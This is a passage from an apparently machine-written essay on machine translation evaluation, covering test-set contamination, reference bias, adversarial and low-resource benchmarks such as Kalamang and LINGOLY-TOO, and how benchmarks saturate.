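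| Model | FLORES, TransRubric | WMT 2026, TransRubric | FLORES, GEMBA | WMT 2026, GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 87.1 | 92.3 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.9 | 84.1 | 91.7 | 80.2 |
| Hy-MT2 30B | 92.1 | 73.0 | 90.9 | 75.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 66.5 | 87.5 | 67.0 |

All six did worse on the new test, by 6 to 23 points on TransRubric. Contamination of FLORES could explain the drop, but so could many other things. FLORES consists of single sentences, while WMT uses whole documents and covers different languages. WMT also planned to attach instructions in 2026, such as to use a formal style or keep a file's formatting, and to count a failure to follow them as a translation error.

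Comparing how far two models' scores fall from FLORES to a new test set cancels out any difference in difficulty that affects both models equally. The gap that remains evidently depends on what each judge penalises, so it is poor evidence about exposure. On TransRubric, Gemma fell by 10.8 points and Claude by 5.9, which would suggest that Gemma's FLORES score was inflated by about 5 points more than Claude's, but on GEMBA both fell by about 12 points. High scores on FLORES also leave little room for a better model to show its advantage, so two models can score the same there and differ on a harder test even if neither has memorised anything.

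FLORES probably has no suitable unexposed reference model, because any model good enough for the comparison will have trained on web data collected after FLORES was released. The 2026 test may not be new to *Hy-MT3* either, because the test's source documents were due for release on 18 June and the model appeared in November.

References are also changing. WMT describes its 2026 references as either machine output that people have edited or translations selected and reviewed automatically, and many language pairs have no references. This saves money, but an edited reference keeps some of the original system's wording. That system, and any model trained on its output, will then score higher on BLEU, much as if it had seen the answers.

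Automatic judges may have a similar preference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports one reference-free judge's ranking of the 2026 entries. Human translations made by editing machine output had the best average rank, 1.3, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. The edited translations may be more polished, or the judge may penalise translations that depart from the structure of the source. Telling which explanation is right requires human ratings.

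### Examples chosen because models fail them

Another response to high scores on old tests is to collect only difficult examples. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gathered 3,456 of them in 109 languages between May and September 2026. For each example, a contributor supplied a source, a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. The platform accepted the example only if at least eight of ten translation systems broke a rule, and another contributor then reviewed it.

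One source sentence is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." All the leading systems translated "nurses" with the usual Czech word, which is feminine, even though holders of a men's record are men. Every word in the sentence is common, so this error may be a natural case of the compositional failure that SCAN and CoGnition test for.

On a subset of 911 difficult text examples, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules for 37% to 44%, depending on which language model checked the translations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 28% to 36%, and Google Translate for 1% to 4%. When the same language models rated the general quality of Gemini's translations without the rules, they gave scores between 72 and 95 out of 100.

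Gemini's 40% pass rate shows that a model can have a high average score on ordinary text and still make mistakes that any fluent reader would notice. It doesn't mean that Gemini mistranslates 60% of ordinary text, because the researchers chose the examples to expose failures, and they say that the benchmark is not meant to estimate the quality a typical user would get. Nor does it mean that Gemini's FLORES score came from memory, since a model that had never seen any benchmark would also score badly here.

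### A language the model has never met

The most radical way to make a test new is to use a language that is practically absent from the training data and put everything the model needs in the prompt. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian New Guinea. They gave language models a linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences.

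The best model at the time, Claude 2, scored 44.7 chrF from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Since the models could do very little without the materials, most of this ability must have come from the prompt.

It is less clear what the models learned from the grammar book. Grammar books contain explanations, such as where the verb goes, and many example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave models the two parts separately. Almost all the improvement came from the example sentences. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on a small set of parallel sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

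The Kalamang scores are good evidence that a model can learn to translate from a few examples, but weak evidence that it can apply a written rule of grammar. Testing whether it can apply a rule requires sentences that depend on one the examples don't illustrate.

Kalamang is also a less safe choice than it was in 2023, because the grammar is free online and a newer model may have trained on it. To check for this, researchers can repeat the test without the book. If the model can still translate into Kalamang, its score with the book no longer measures what it learned from the book.

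Test designers can disguise an existing language instead of finding one that no model has seen. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Korgul and colleagues, 2025) does this with puzzles from linguistics olympiads, in which contestants work out how an unfamiliar language functions from a few translated examples. It respells the words consistently, so that the reasoning required stays the same but the language is no longer recognisable. The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 to 0.48.

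Part of that fall probably occurs because the model can no longer use its knowledge of the real languages. But respelling also breaks words into unusual tokens, which could make a puzzle harder even for a model that knew nothing about the language. Puzzles in an invented language, respelled in the same way, could serve as a control, like the private questions in Opoku and Banahene's audit.

### How new tests grow old

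Once a test set's answers are public, later models may be trained on them. WMT, for example, releases its sources, references and human ratings after each campaign. Researchers can still use a released test set as unseen data for a model they train themselves, as Kocyigit and colleagues did with WMT 2024.

The *Last Translation Benchmark* could become outdated especially fast. When Zouhar and colleagues put an example's rules in the prompt, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. The rules can be downloaded with the examples, and a model that had memorised the rules might gain nearly as much without getting better at spotting such problems itself. The researchers plan to keep adding examples and updating the systems that contributors have to defeat.

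Keeping the answers private seems the obvious alternative, but one large study found no sign that it keeps a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone has reached. To measure this, they take the best score s₁, the fifth-best s₅ and the number of test items n, with scores written as fractions:

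SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

saturation index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE]²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are within the expected noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more). The share was 43% among benchmarks under two years old and 55% among those over five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Private and public benchmarks had similar index values.

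Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the test data does not appear to prevent saturation. The evidence is weak, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%.

Their other main finding, that larger tests are less saturated, follows partly from the formula. If the top score is 92% and the fifth is 88%, the index is 0.75 for a test with 1,000 items and 0.41 for one with 10,000. The formula also uses the square root of n where the usual formula uses n, which makes the noise estimate larger. With n, the index for the 1,000-item test would be almost zero, and the test would not be considered saturated.

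Saturation and contamination can occur separately. If five models have all learned a task and score between 94% and 95%, the benchmark is saturated even though nothing has leaked. If one model has trained on the test and scores 95% while the other four score 60%, the benchmark is contaminated but not saturated. Leaks into the training data of all five models could also produce scores between 94% and 95%, so the saturation index can't be used to distinguish mastery from shared exposure to the test. A private test is meant to prevent leaks, but it can still become saturated as models improve.

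A private test set is most useful alongside a public one. If a random half of the items is held back, the two halves differ in difficulty only by chance. With 1,000 items in each half and item scores that have a standard deviation of 25 points, the scores of a model that had seen neither half should differ by no more than about 2 points 95% of the time. A lead of 6 points on the public half would be good evidence that the public score is inflated.

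The private half of the test set also needs protection, because testing a commercial model means sending it the source sentences, which the developer could keep. The designers can keep the reference translations to themselves, and they should replace the private items from time to time.
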